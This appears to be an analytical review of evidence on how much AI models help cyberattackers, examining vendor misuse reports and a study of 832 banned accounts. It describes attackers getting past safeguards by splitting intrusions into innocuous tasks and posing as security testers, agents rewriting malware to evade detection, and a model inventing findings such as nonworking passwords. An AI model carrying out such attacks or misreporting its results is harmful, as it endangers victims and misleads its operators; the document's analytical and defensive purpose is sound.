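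Speed matters most when attackers and defenders are racing to act on the same information. Suppose a software maker announces a flaw, and every ten days half of the organisations still exposed install the patch. An attacker who needs 14 days to exploit the flaw will find 38% of the original organisations still exposed, while one who needs a single day will find 93%.

The best remaining argument for low uplift is that scale has limits. The NCSC found that the frameworks are noisy on a network, which helps defenders notice them, although future versions may be quieter. Spies who need to stay hidden for months may therefore gain little from them. The agency also wrote that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

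A tenfold increase in break-ins could raise criminals' profits by much less than tenfold. Hughes and colleagues describe administration, customer management and cashing out as major obstacles to growth for criminal businesses, and attackers with the same tools will compete for the same victims. Victims would still have to deal with ten times as many intrusions, and a hospital can lose its computer systems to an intruder who never makes any money from the attack.

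## What changed when skilled actors appeared in the record?

Skilled groups had been in the misuse record since February 2024, but they had mostly used AI for translation, research and debugging. In November 2025, Anthropic described a state-backed group that used a model to carry out most of an attack. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing criminals, students and a lone activist using models in much the same way.

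These cases are strong evidence that the models were useful to attackers. They are weaker evidence of how much the models added, because several of the actors were good at breaking into networks before they used them.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "generative threat group"). *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the group as Chinese state-sponsored, well resourced and professionally coordinated. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

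The operators built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A person entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small technical jobs and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told the model they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude mapped the networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People approved the main steps, such as moving from searching to breaking in. In one of Anthropic's examples, a person spent two to ten minutes on a sequence that took Claude one to four hours.

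Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, the figure Bengio and colleagues quoted. It also reported some limits. The framework relied mostly on free hacking tools, and its custom parts connected those tools to the model without adding new capabilities. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

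Many outsiders doubted the account. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that some researchers thought it overstated or even "made up". In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why the models would do what attackers want 90% of the time when everyone else gets refusals and nonsense. The article compared AI to Metasploit, a hacking toolkit used for decades without making attacks much more severe. It also raised the question of whether the group would have broken into more organisations by traditional methods.

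Tentler's objection is much weaker now that agents have done well in Yu and colleagues' trial and RAND's retest. Ars Technica's question is harder to answer because it depends on what would have happened without AI.

The low success rate doesn't settle whether AI helped the attackers. Suppose "a handful" means four break-ins out of 30 targets, or 13%. If people did 10–20% of the work, the same staff working by hand might have had time for only three to six targets. They would have needed to break into four of six to match the AI campaign, and they couldn't have matched it with only three.

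This comparison assumes that the number of staff was fixed and that people would have needed to do everything the model did, but a government can assign more people. With five or ten times as many hackers, the group might have broken into the same organisations without AI, and the uplift would have been the labour saved. Nobody outside the group knows how many more hackers it could have assigned.

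### Google's reports of November 2025 and May 2026

In the same month as Anthropic's report, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers had begun using "novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". It listed five malicious programs with AI components, three that it had seen in real operations and two that it considered experimental. One of the experimental programs prompted Gemini to rewrite its code to avoid antivirus software, but it couldn't yet compromise a victim's computer.

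One of the programs in real use belonged to APT28, another name for Forest Blizzard, the Russian group in the record since February 2024. In June 2025 Google found the group using it against Ukraine. The program gets commands from an AI model and runs them on the victim's computer, which Google had never seen malware do in a live operation. However, it only requested commands to collect system information and copy documents. A competent programmer could have written these in advance, so the uplift may have been close to zero.

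Another case in the same report may have involved more uplift and less novelty. A group with suspected links to China used Gemini to learn how to work in cloud systems and other environments it didn't know. Google counted this as a productivity gain, although the group may have reached systems it couldn't have handled before.

Google had a better baseline for TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian group known to have relied on public tools. With research help from Gemini, the group started developing its own malware, which Google called "an evolution in the group's capability". The group might also have hired a better programmer, so AI may not account for all of the change. The group also pasted a script into Gemini that contained the address of its control server, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

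In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. Prominent criminals had planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool, although the attacker still needed a valid password. Google worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw, which may have prevented the attack.

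Google doesn't think the criminals used Gemini, so it had no conversation to examine. It inferred AI's role from the code, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These features suggest that a model wrote the script, but a person could have found the flaw first. Google also cites the flaw itself as evidence, because the developer had written a mistaken exception into the login rules. It notes that language models are good at spotting such errors, while conventional scanners tend to miss them.

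In the calculation with two invented worlds, a single confirmed novel case ruled out the no-gain world. This exploit is close to being such a case, but experienced criminals might have found or bought something similar without AI.

### Anthropic's cases of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose its "most notable and novel" cases and warned that they "aren't typical misuse". These cases show what some attackers managed, but estimating how common such attacks are requires a broader set, such as the 832 banned accounts with risk scores in the next section.

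The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved the more capable Fable and Mythos models, and it was a case of illicit distillation, in which a rival developer secretly trains its own model on Claude's answers. The cases therefore probably understate what the best models could do for someone who got around their safeguards. They probably also overstate what a typical attacker achieved in those months.

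#### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI" and looks for it in speed, scale and depth. Speed is how fast the actor works, and scale is how many victims the actor can handle. Anthropic says less about depth, but its examples suggest that depth includes how far the actor gets into a system and how much specialist knowledge the attack requires.

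This definition is close to U(s), but for most cases Anthropic gives only the result with AI. For example, it reports that an attacker stole a company's data within hours of getting in, but not how long the theft would have taken without AI.

The three measures can also move in different directions. An attacker who targets ten times as many companies may get less far into each, so an overall figure depends on how an analyst weighs scale against depth.

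#### Four cases compared

| Case | Skill before AI | What the AI did | Outcome | Probable result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Very high, if the link to Midnight Blizzard is right | Rebuilt malware, ran phishing, executed parts of the intrusions | Over 20 organisations targeted, email taken from at least eight | Similar espionage, with more staff and slower retooling |
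| GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | High for the collective, mixed for individuals | Searched for passwords, explored systems, extracted data | Thefts within hours, some reaching hundreds or thousands of the victims' customers | Large thefts, probably slower and fewer |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking group | Some training, since two were undergraduates in computing | Searched for software flaws, wrote exploits, ran reconnaissance | About 50 organisations targeted, several breached, new flaws found | Some intrusions, but probably far fewer new flaws |
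| GTG-50029, lone hacktivist | Unknown | Developed an exploit, managed agents, helped build a search platform | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Unknown |

The last column is a judgement based on the facts in the other columns, and it is best supported for GTG-20006. Midnight Blizzard carried out the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, before attackers had useful chatbots. The operators of GTG-20006 attacked ministries, embassies and drone makers, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole more than 300,000 identity records from an agency in North Africa. A Russian intelligence service could have done most of this with enough people.

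AI's clearest contribution to GTG-20006 was speed. When a security product detected one of the group's malicious programs, AI agents rewrote the program until the product no longer detected it. Groups used to do this rewriting themselves, so each detection slowed them down. Anthropic thinks a capable attacker could now, "at least in theory", replace tools faster than defenders can learn to recognise them. Microsoft had separately described one of the group's methods in July 2026, so part of Anthropic's account has outside support.

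ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. It had already carried out several large thefts, but that doesn't show how skilled each affiliate was. One suspected affiliate ran an operation that searched 1.8 million phone apps for passwords and keys but left some of its own keys exposed. In another affiliate's attack, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic observed that operators often gave the AI a general goal and may not have understood the system they were attacking, in which case the AI supplied knowledge as well as labour.

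GTG-10007 is the strongest case for a new capability. The group set up agents to look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, and one effort produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The operators confirmed several new flaws in a major security product in their own test environment. One of the group's undergraduates had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. That student was not a beginner, but a small group that included students is unlikely to have found so many flaws so quickly without AI.

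The hacktivist, a French speaker, spent a month attacking European political parties, news organisations and think tanks, using stolen access to AI models. With Claude's help, the hacktivist developed an exploit for an undocumented flaw and used it against at least four websites. The hacktivist also built a search engine of tens of millions of leaked records for looking up people connected with the political movement it targeted. Anthropic doesn't attribute any earlier attacks to the hacktivist, and a month of work with AI can't show what they could do before.

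### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

Anthropic's main conclusion is that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". A case supports this only if the attack used to take expert skill and the attacker lacked that skill. GTG-20006 doesn't qualify if the link to Midnight Blizzard is right, and ShinyHunters was an established collective, though some of its affiliates may have been unskilled.

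GTG-10007 fits a little better, but a retelling has already dropped some details about its members. Anthropic wrote that two of the group's operators were undergraduates. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) attributes the whole operation to two undergraduates and doesn't mention the internship or the job interview. A reader of that summary would probably overestimate how much AI did for the group.

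The hacktivist is the best candidate, and Anthropic uses the case to argue that AI can turn "low-level" hacktivists into advanced attackers. But the hacktivist could have been skilled despite working alone. The campaign involved custom software and several kinds of intrusion. AI might have helped an experienced programmer work faster, or it might have written code that the hacktivist couldn't have written.

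Anthropic also argues that the quality of an operation is no longer a reliable clue to who is behind it. If that is right, investigators can't tell from a polished attack alone whether the attacker is skilled, either way. They need evidence from before the attacker used AI, such as old code, past jobs or earlier attacks.

The cases do support the narrower claim that one person or a small group can now do work that used to take a team. Suppose an attack once needed five experts for a month. If AI does the work of four of them, the attack still needs one expert. If AI also replaces the fifth expert's judgement, almost anyone can carry out the attack. Anthropic's cases are good evidence that AI can save labour on this scale. RAND's retest is better evidence that AI can replace an expert's judgement, because the agents needed only simple instructions, though they attacked practice systems.

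The software around the models has also become easier to get. In 2025, GTG-1002 had to build its own attack framework. By September 2026, Anthropic was finding groups that used free public frameworks, which do much of the same work and so replace some of the skill an attacker needed in 2025.

Anthropic's own cases suggest that state and criminal groups still differ in more than intent, which Anthropic writes is now the main difference between them. GTG-20006 broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests connected with Ukraine, which required knowledge of the targets and a long plan. The ShinyHunters affiliates mostly took whatever they could reach. An agent can speed up either kind of attack, but GTG-20006's Russian operators had a better idea of what was worth stealing and how to get near it.

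### Crediting AI with the actor's own ability

Readers of the mundane reports could have concluded from weak actors' results that AI was useless, whereas the newer reports could lead them to credit AI with everything a capable group achieved while using it. In the earlier notation, that would mean treating Y(s,1) as the uplift, which overstates the uplift by Y(s,0), the amount the group would have achieved without AI.

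Crediting AI with every break-in by someone who uses it overstates uplift more for skilled actors. Suppose AI helps a beginner and an expert each break into two more companies a month, taking the beginner from none to two and the expert from ten to twelve. Crediting AI with all of these break-ins gives the right uplift for the beginner but overstates the expert's by a factor of six.

Anthropic came close to this error when it wrote that GTG-1002 had reached an "operational scale typically associated with nation-state campaigns". That scale may be normal for a state-sponsored group. Anthropic also suggested that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks like this one, which applies a skilled group's result to weaker groups. Later experiments made the suggestion more plausible, but GTG-1002 wasn't evidence for it.

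Two propaganda operations in Anthropic's 2026 report illustrate how much an actor's existing resources can matter. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Few real readers responded, and Anthropic rated the operation two out of six on the scale OpenAI also uses. A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic used Claude to help write scripts and posts, and Anthropic rated it four. It broadcast daily on an FM station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had set up in 2017. The Russian operation had an audience before it used AI, which probably explains much of the difference.

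The amount of work an AI does is also a poor guide to the harm it adds. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it reported. Its clearest information about labour concerns a religious affairs intelligence unit in China. According to The Next Web, the unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to one office, which now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. That suggests a large saving in labour, but nobody can calculate the uplift without figures for the unit's earlier output.

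### The scientists in the biology cases

Most of the biology trials tested whether AI can help untrained people, but the people in Anthropic's five biological misuse cases were working scientists. Anthropic didn't claim that any of them intended harm. It investigated them because their research could support biological weapons development and because they or their suppliers had evaded its regional restrictions or safeguards.

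Claude's contribution varied by case. A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks. The researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic's safeguards blocked this work on its stronger models. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. In another case, the more capable Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour, and supplied the main hypothesis and experimental design. The safeguards allowed this because the proposal focused on weakening a virus.

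Both users were trained scientists, so the contrast suggests that the model made a large difference, but their tasks also differed. A scientist with access to a specialised laboratory can usually write a grant application without AI. The AI probably saved days or weeks of desk work, and much work remains between a proposal and a laboratory result.

In a third case, safeguards blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more harmful. The platform the scientists used to access Claude later began sending such requests to more permissive models, and Claude edited some of the project's research documents. Anthropic could see that the research continued, but it couldn't see all the help the scientists got elsewhere.

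The other two cases involved toxins, and the safeguards blocked little of the work. Anthropic had designed the safeguards to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons, but these researchers were designing new molecules that could become medicines or poisons. Safeguards aimed at novices may therefore do little to limit what experts gain.

Anthropic also observes that people who state a harmful purpose openly are often unsophisticated, while capable actors can make each request look like ordinary research. A company that mainly looks for stated intent will therefore catch mostly weak actors, even if trained scientists are getting more help. Searching by user identity finds different cases, but also much harmless work. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

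The five cases show that trained people are using the models for dangerous research, which the novice trials could not show. Anthropic doesn't regard the cases as evidence that an AI-assisted biological attack is imminent.

### Did the models, the actors or the detection change?

A record of misuse can become more alarming even if AI's contribution stays the same. Suppose weak actors break into one company a month without AI and two with it, while skilled actors break into ten without it and eleven with it. AI adds one break-in a month for both groups. If a report covers nine weak actors and one skilled one, all using AI, they average 2.9 break-ins a month. If the next report covers five of each, the average more than doubles to 6.5 because a larger share of the actors are skilled.

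Companies' choice of cases has also shifted toward more striking ones. Microsoft and OpenAI presented their 2024 cases as samples, but Anthropic picked its most notable ones, so it is fairer to compare Anthropic's striking cases with each other. In the most autonomous attack Anthropic had found by June 2025, people still directed the operation closely. In GTG-1002, three months later, people mostly approved the model's work. By September 2026, several unrelated groups were running agents for hours or days with little supervision.

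Detection has improved too. After GTG-1002, Anthropic upgraded its systems for spotting malicious hacking and began testing early warning tools for autonomous attacks. Some cases from 2026 might have gone undetected a year earlier. The upgrades can't explain GTG-1002 itself, which Anthropic caught before making them. But a campaign that sends thousands of requests, several per second at its peak, is easier to notice than a request to polish an email. Companies may therefore catch a larger share of the attackers who rely on agents than of those who use AI lightly.

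New actors explain some of the change, but GTG-20006 and ShinyHunters appear to be established groups that gave AI a larger role. Another established actor, a Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, had attacked hotel booking and financial companies before using similar methods against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The actor also tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, all unsuccessful, and evidently expected a better model to be worth the effort.

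The best evidence that AI itself improved is a RAND test from outside the record, which gave newer agents the same challenges that people with chatbots had mostly failed. Neither a change in the attackers nor better detection can explain the result. Because the established groups also moved from asking AI for advice to delegating attacks to it, better models and agent software are the most likely main cause of the shift. Changes in detection and case selection probably make the shift look sharper than it was.

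How much seems to have changed also depends on which company's reports one reads. OpenAI's reports from the summer and autumn of 2026 deal with propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two Chinese campaigns whose posts attracted little or no response. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two more influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. These reports don't cover whether hackers were using ChatGPT, and anyone who read only them would think that little had changed since 2024. In the June report, OpenAI also repeated an earlier finding that China's covert online operations emphasise Chinese models running on local computers, which OpenAI can't monitor.

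Google and Microsoft described a much larger change. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported on Google's September update, and Google Threat Intelligence Group titled its next update, in November, "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Google's short companion post, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), said that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" while promoting a Google security product. Microsoft (2026) wrote in its annual report for the year to June 2026 that AI had shortened the security cycle "from days to minutes". *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says* (Geller, 2026) highlighted automated ransomware attacks as one of the changes.

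Both companies sell protection against such attacks, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the threat, but they had the same reason when they published their modest verdicts in 2024 and early 2025. Their new claims are also about different things from their earlier ones. Microsoft was looking for novel techniques in 2024 and describing speed in 2026, so an attack that now takes minutes instead of days might not have counted as novel by its 2024 standard.

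## Can data on 832 banned accounts separate skill from AI contribution?

Anthropic picked the cases in its September 2026 report because they were striking. Three months earlier, it had published data on a much larger group. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It graded each actor's technical skill and scored how much the model could contribute to the harm. Having both measures for the same people raises the question of whether they can show if AI does more for skilled actors or for weak ones.

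### How Anthropic chose and scored the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned more accounts that year, but Guru and colleagues kept only the 832 with enough detail to identify the attacker's techniques. The data therefore probably leaves out people who asked for only one small thing before Anthropic banned them.

The researchers matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 broad tactics, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. They recorded 13,873 observations, which covered all 14 tactics. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts.

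| Part of the score | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical skill, intelligence about the actor, attempts to evade detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the requested harm, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from safety classifiers (programs that flag harmful requests) and investigators' view of actual or potential consequences |

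Claude grades the actor's technical skill from their prompts and tool use. It considers how much expertise the work requires, how capable the actor seems and whether the tools are custom-made.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues add the parts because they want to notice cases where one is missing. For example, an inexperienced user might accidentally produce a dangerous exploit while experimenting with a coding agent, or someone might build working malware that has no known victim yet. If the inexperienced user gets 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact, the sum is 50 but the product is zero. The researchers accept that adding the parts makes the score a measure of how concerning a case is, rather than a prediction of whether an attack will succeed.

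Adding the threat, vulnerability and impact scores is sensible for deciding which accounts deserve attention, but the total mixes the actor's skill with the model's contribution. An expert with 30 points for threat, 15 for vulnerability and 10 for impact gets the same total, 55, as a beginner with 10, 30 and 15.

The vulnerability part comes closest to measuring AI's contribution, but it rates what the model could do towards the requested harm regardless of who is asking, so it doesn't measure uplift. A beginner and an expert who request the same malware through the same interface should get similar scores, even though the expert could have written it alone.

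### What the scores looked like

Most of the actors used Claude to prepare attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used it to develop malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement (getting from one machine to others inside a network). The median account used AI for 16 techniques.

Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the total score, to avoid partly comparing skill with itself, and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means that the two measures rise together perfectly. If both measures followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.28 would put about 59% of the more skilled half of the accounts in the upper half for the rest of the score, compared with 41% of the less skilled half.

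The number of techniques was an equally weak guide; its correlation with risk was 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter companion post, reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002, which scored 100, used 30 techniques, but so did some low-risk accounts.

Lateral movement was the strongest marker of high risk. The 54 accounts that used AI for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

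From these results, Guru and colleagues concluded that skill is a weak predictor of uplift, and that the actors who gained most "simply used Claude for more hands-on techniques". Others put it more strongly. Grable (2026) wrote in *AI-Enabled Threats*, a post on a security vendor's blog, that technical sophistication "barely predicts risk at all". Help Net Security credited AI with closing the skill gap in its headline, *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*.

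### Does skill barely predict uplift?

The correlation of 0.28 means that the more skilled accounts tended to score slightly higher on everything else. If everything else measured uplift, this would suggest that skilled actors gain a little more from AI than weak ones do, which differs from the headline claim.

But the rest of the score includes things other than uplift. Attempts to evade detection earn points, and good evasion takes skill. Experts may also plan their attacks better, which would give those attacks a larger impact. Both would produce a positive correlation even if AI contributed nothing. Points for clear intent probably have the opposite effect, since Anthropic has observed elsewhere that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often unsophisticated. A single correlation can't show how these effects balance.

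The skill grades are also uncertain, because Claude infers them from conversations in which it is already helping the actor. Random mistakes in grading make a correlation look weaker than it is. For example, if 60% of the variation in each measure were real and the rest were noise, a true correlation of 0.47 would be measured as 0.28. Mistakes that affect both measures in the same direction could make the correlation look stronger. A long, detailed conversation, for instance, might lead Claude to overrate the actor's skill and investigators to overrate the impact.

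As a further check, Guru and colleagues removed skill from the total. The six highest-scoring accounts stayed in the same order, and the old and new rankings of all 832 accounts had a correlation of 0.96. This supports their narrower point that the skill grade didn't create the high scores. It is weak evidence about uplift, because removing a small part of a total usually changes the ranking little. If skill grades varied a third as much as the rest of the score, we would expect a correlation of about 0.96.

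The finding about lateral movement has a similar problem. An attacker has to be inside a network before moving around it, so those 54 accounts may belong to people who were already good at breaking in. The researchers also list lateral movement among the activities with the highest risk weight per actor, so some of the gap may come from how they built the score.

The small difference in technique counts between skilled and unskilled actors isn't enough to separate skill from AI contribution either. Anthropic's explanation is that AI now does technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. That may be right, but nobody counted how many techniques these people used before they had Claude. Excluding accounts with too little detail may also have removed many unskilled people who used only one or two techniques, which would make the two groups look more alike.

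### How banning can distort the correlation

Even perfect measures of skill and AI contribution could give a misleading correlation, because the study includes only people Anthropic caught. Consider a hypothetical group of 100 malicious users, with 25 in each combination of high or low skill and high or low AI contribution. Half of the skilled users and half of the unskilled users get a high contribution from AI, so the correlation is zero.

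Now suppose the company misses the 25 users who are low on both, because they do little that would attract attention. Of the 75 who remain, all 25 unskilled users have a high AI contribution, but only 25 of the 50 skilled users do, so the correlation is −0.5. An analyst would conclude that AI contributes more for unskilled attackers, although this isn't true among all 100 users.

The result depends on which group is missing.

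| Group the company misses | Correlation among the other 75 |
|---|---|
| Low skill, low AI contribution | −0.5 |
| High skill, high AI contribution | −0.5 |
| High skill, low AI contribution | +0.5 |
| Low skill, high AI contribution | +0.5 |

Selection can also hide a real link. *W as the Edge of a Wedge* (2024), a paper on quantum physics, mentions a case of this that the economist Arthur Pigou described in 1911. In another hypothetical population of 100 users, 40 are high on both measures, 40 are low on both, and 10 are in each of the mixed groups. The correlation is 0.6, so skilled users tend to get more from AI. If the company catches everyone except 31 of the 40 users who are low on both, the correlation among those caught is only 0.27, almost the same as the figure in Anthropic's study.

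The true correlation between skill and AI contribution could also be lower than 0.28. If Anthropic misses state-backed groups that use Claude only for routine work, the data leaves out skilled users who got little from the model, which inflates the measured correlation.

*Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (2023) explains that selection doesn't distort the association between two traits when each trait multiplies the chance of selection by a fixed amount, whatever the other trait is. Suppose high skill halves the chance of getting caught and a high AI contribution quadruples it. If the company catches 10% of users who are low on both, it catches 40% of unskilled users with a high AI contribution, 5% of skilled users with a low one and 20% of skilled users with a high one. If the four groups are the same size, skill and AI contribution have zero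 correlation both among all users and among those caught.

Unless Anthropic knows how likely it was to catch each kind of user, a correlation of 0.28 among banned accounts is compatible with a strong link, a weak one or none among all malicious users.

### Why did more accounts score medium or higher?

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations with less effort.

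Almost all of the change was from low risk to medium. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecommunications company's annual report on data breaches, used the first eleven months of the same data, which covered 793 actors. Fewer than 1% of them were in the high or critical categories.

The actors' requests changed much less than their scores. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. The use of AI for account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9%, and for automated data theft by 6.2%. Its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

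A modest change in scores can move many accounts across a threshold if many are close to it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about six points would raise the share of accounts above the threshold from 33.5% to 56.1%. This increase in the share doesn't mean that the typical account became 1.7 times as dangerous.

#### A change in who was caught

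The share can also rise without any account becoming riskier than a similar account was before. Suppose 20% of weak accounts and 86% of skilled accounts score medium or higher throughout the year, but the skilled accounts grow from 20% of the total to 55%. The shares for the two halves are then:

0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 86% = 33.2%

0.45 × 20% + 0.55 × 86% = 56.3%

These figures almost exactly match Anthropic's, even though AI gives nobody more help in the second half than in the first. The same overall figures would also appear if the mix of actors stayed the same and many more weak accounts scored medium or higher.

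| | First half | Second half, more skilled accounts | Second half, riskier weak accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled accounts as a share of the total | 20% | 55% | 20% |
| Weak accounts scoring medium or higher | 20% | 20% | 49% |
| Skilled accounts scoring medium or higher | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| All accounts scoring medium or higher | 33% | 56% | 56% |

In the middle column's scenario, Anthropic caught more skilled people. In the last column's scenario, low-skilled actors began doing more dangerous things with AI, which is much closer to what Guru and colleagues believe happened.

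The correlation reported in the study makes it unlikely that a change in the mix explains the whole rise. The example depends on a strong link between skill and risk, with a gap of 66 percentage points between skilled and weak accounts. Skill's correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28. Its correlation with the total score, which includes skill, would be higher and might reach about 0.54 if skill grades vary a third as much as the rest. If scores follow a bell curve, that would mean a gap of roughly 36 points between the more and less skilled halves of the accounts. The same change in the mix would then raise the overall share by about 12.6 points (0.35 × 36), a little over half of the actual rise.

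The effect could be larger if Claude's grades miss much of the actors' real skill. It could also be smaller, since an increase in skilled accounts from 20% to 55% in six months would be dramatic, and Anthropic hasn't reported such a change. Guru and colleagues did see some movement in that direction in the second half, with "more specialized actors" building tools to exploit weaknesses and control infected machines.

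#### Better detection

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. For example, it could have caught people who would have escaped before, which would raise the average score if those people were more skilled or more ambitious.

Better detection could also raise the score of an account that Anthropic would have caught anyway. The impact part of the score uses the output of safety classifiers, and Verizon lists the "number of detection hits" among the signals behind Anthropic's risk ratings. If an improved classifier flags six of an actor's requests and an older one would have flagged three, the actor may look riskier for the same requests. Unless Anthropic scored both halves of the year with the same classifiers, some of the rise may come from the change in classifiers.

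#### Anthropic's reply

Guru and colleagues argue that detection is only part of the explanation because the actors' behaviour also changed. They saw more actors asking for help with work inside networks, which had previously been limited to a much smaller group. They also saw more "low- and mid-skill actors" using models for live operations as well as for preparation. They concluded that the population was moving towards riskier activities without the actors becoming more skilled.

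This is the right kind of evidence, because a change among weak actors can't come from an increase in the number of skilled ones. It also fits RAND's finding that newer agents needed only simple instructions to solve its hacking challenges. But Guru and colleagues describe the change among low- and mid-skill actors in words, without saying how many there were in each half. Their figures for account discovery and data theft combine all skill levels, so they would also rise if the number of skilled actors in the data increased.

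Lateral movement can't account for much of the change by itself. If the two halves of the year contained equal numbers of accounts, about 94 more accounts scored medium or higher in the second half than in the first, but only 54 used AI for lateral movement all year.

Claude's grades may also have become less accurate as attackers relied more on agents. A skilled operator who used to ask detailed questions about code might now type a short instruction and let the agent do the rest, which could lead Claude to give a lower grade. The data would then contain more actors graded as low-skill carrying out live operations, even though the actors' skill hadn't changed. Because Claude also looks at tool use, a beginner whose agent runs complicated tools could get too high a grade.

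### The same accounts in Verizon's report

Verizon instead used the data to examine whether attackers were using AI for rare techniques. It counted how many known malware or hacking tools already used each technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect".

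The accounts that Anthropic described in June as increasingly dangerous had looked mostly mundane in Verizon's May report. The two descriptions are compatible, because familiar techniques can do more damage when used inside a victim's network than when used to prepare a break-in.

Verizon also had records of actual breaches, which Anthropic's account data lack. Phishing made up 44% of the network break-in techniques that the banned actors sought AI help with. Yet the share of breaches in Verizon's data that began with phishing had barely changed over several years. Verizon suggested that AI might improve less experienced groups' English without making their attacks on organisations more successful. A steady share doesn't rule out more phishing in total, and Verizon didn't measure fraud against individuals. But the comparison suggests that a large number of AI-assisted attempts doesn't necessarily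 mean AI had a large effect.

### The missing breakdowns

Anthropic could answer several of these questions with data it already has, without identifying any of the actors.

| Breakdown | What it would help to settle | In Anthropic's two posts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts at each skill level in each half-year | Whether the mix of actors changed | No |
| Share scoring medium or higher at each skill level, by half-year | Whether weak accounts became riskier | Only the share for all accounts |
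| Live operations at each skill level, by half-year | Whether weak actors moved into victims' networks | Described in words, without numbers |
| The three parts of the score at each skill level | Whether the model's part rises with skill | Only a correlation with the combined remainder |
| Accounts from both halves scored with the same classifiers | Whether better detection raised the scores | No |

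The first two rows would be enough to separate how much of the rise is due to the mix of actors and how much is due to changes within each skill level. The fourth row would replace the correlation of 0.28 with a measure closer to what people want to know. To correct for selection, Anthropic would also need to estimate how many malicious users it misses at each skill level.

Anthropic describes the study's interactive tool as a visualization of the techniques attackers used, and Guru and colleagues add that it assigns risk scores, but neither mentions a breakdown by skill or by half-year. The comparison of 16 and 20 techniques is the only result in the posts that is split by skill level, and it covers the breadth of the actors' requests, not what they gained.

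If a full set of breakdowns confirmed that weak accounts had become riskier, that would be good evidence that weak actors were attempting more with AI than before, but it would not measure their uplift.

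## What evidence could tell the two explanations apart?

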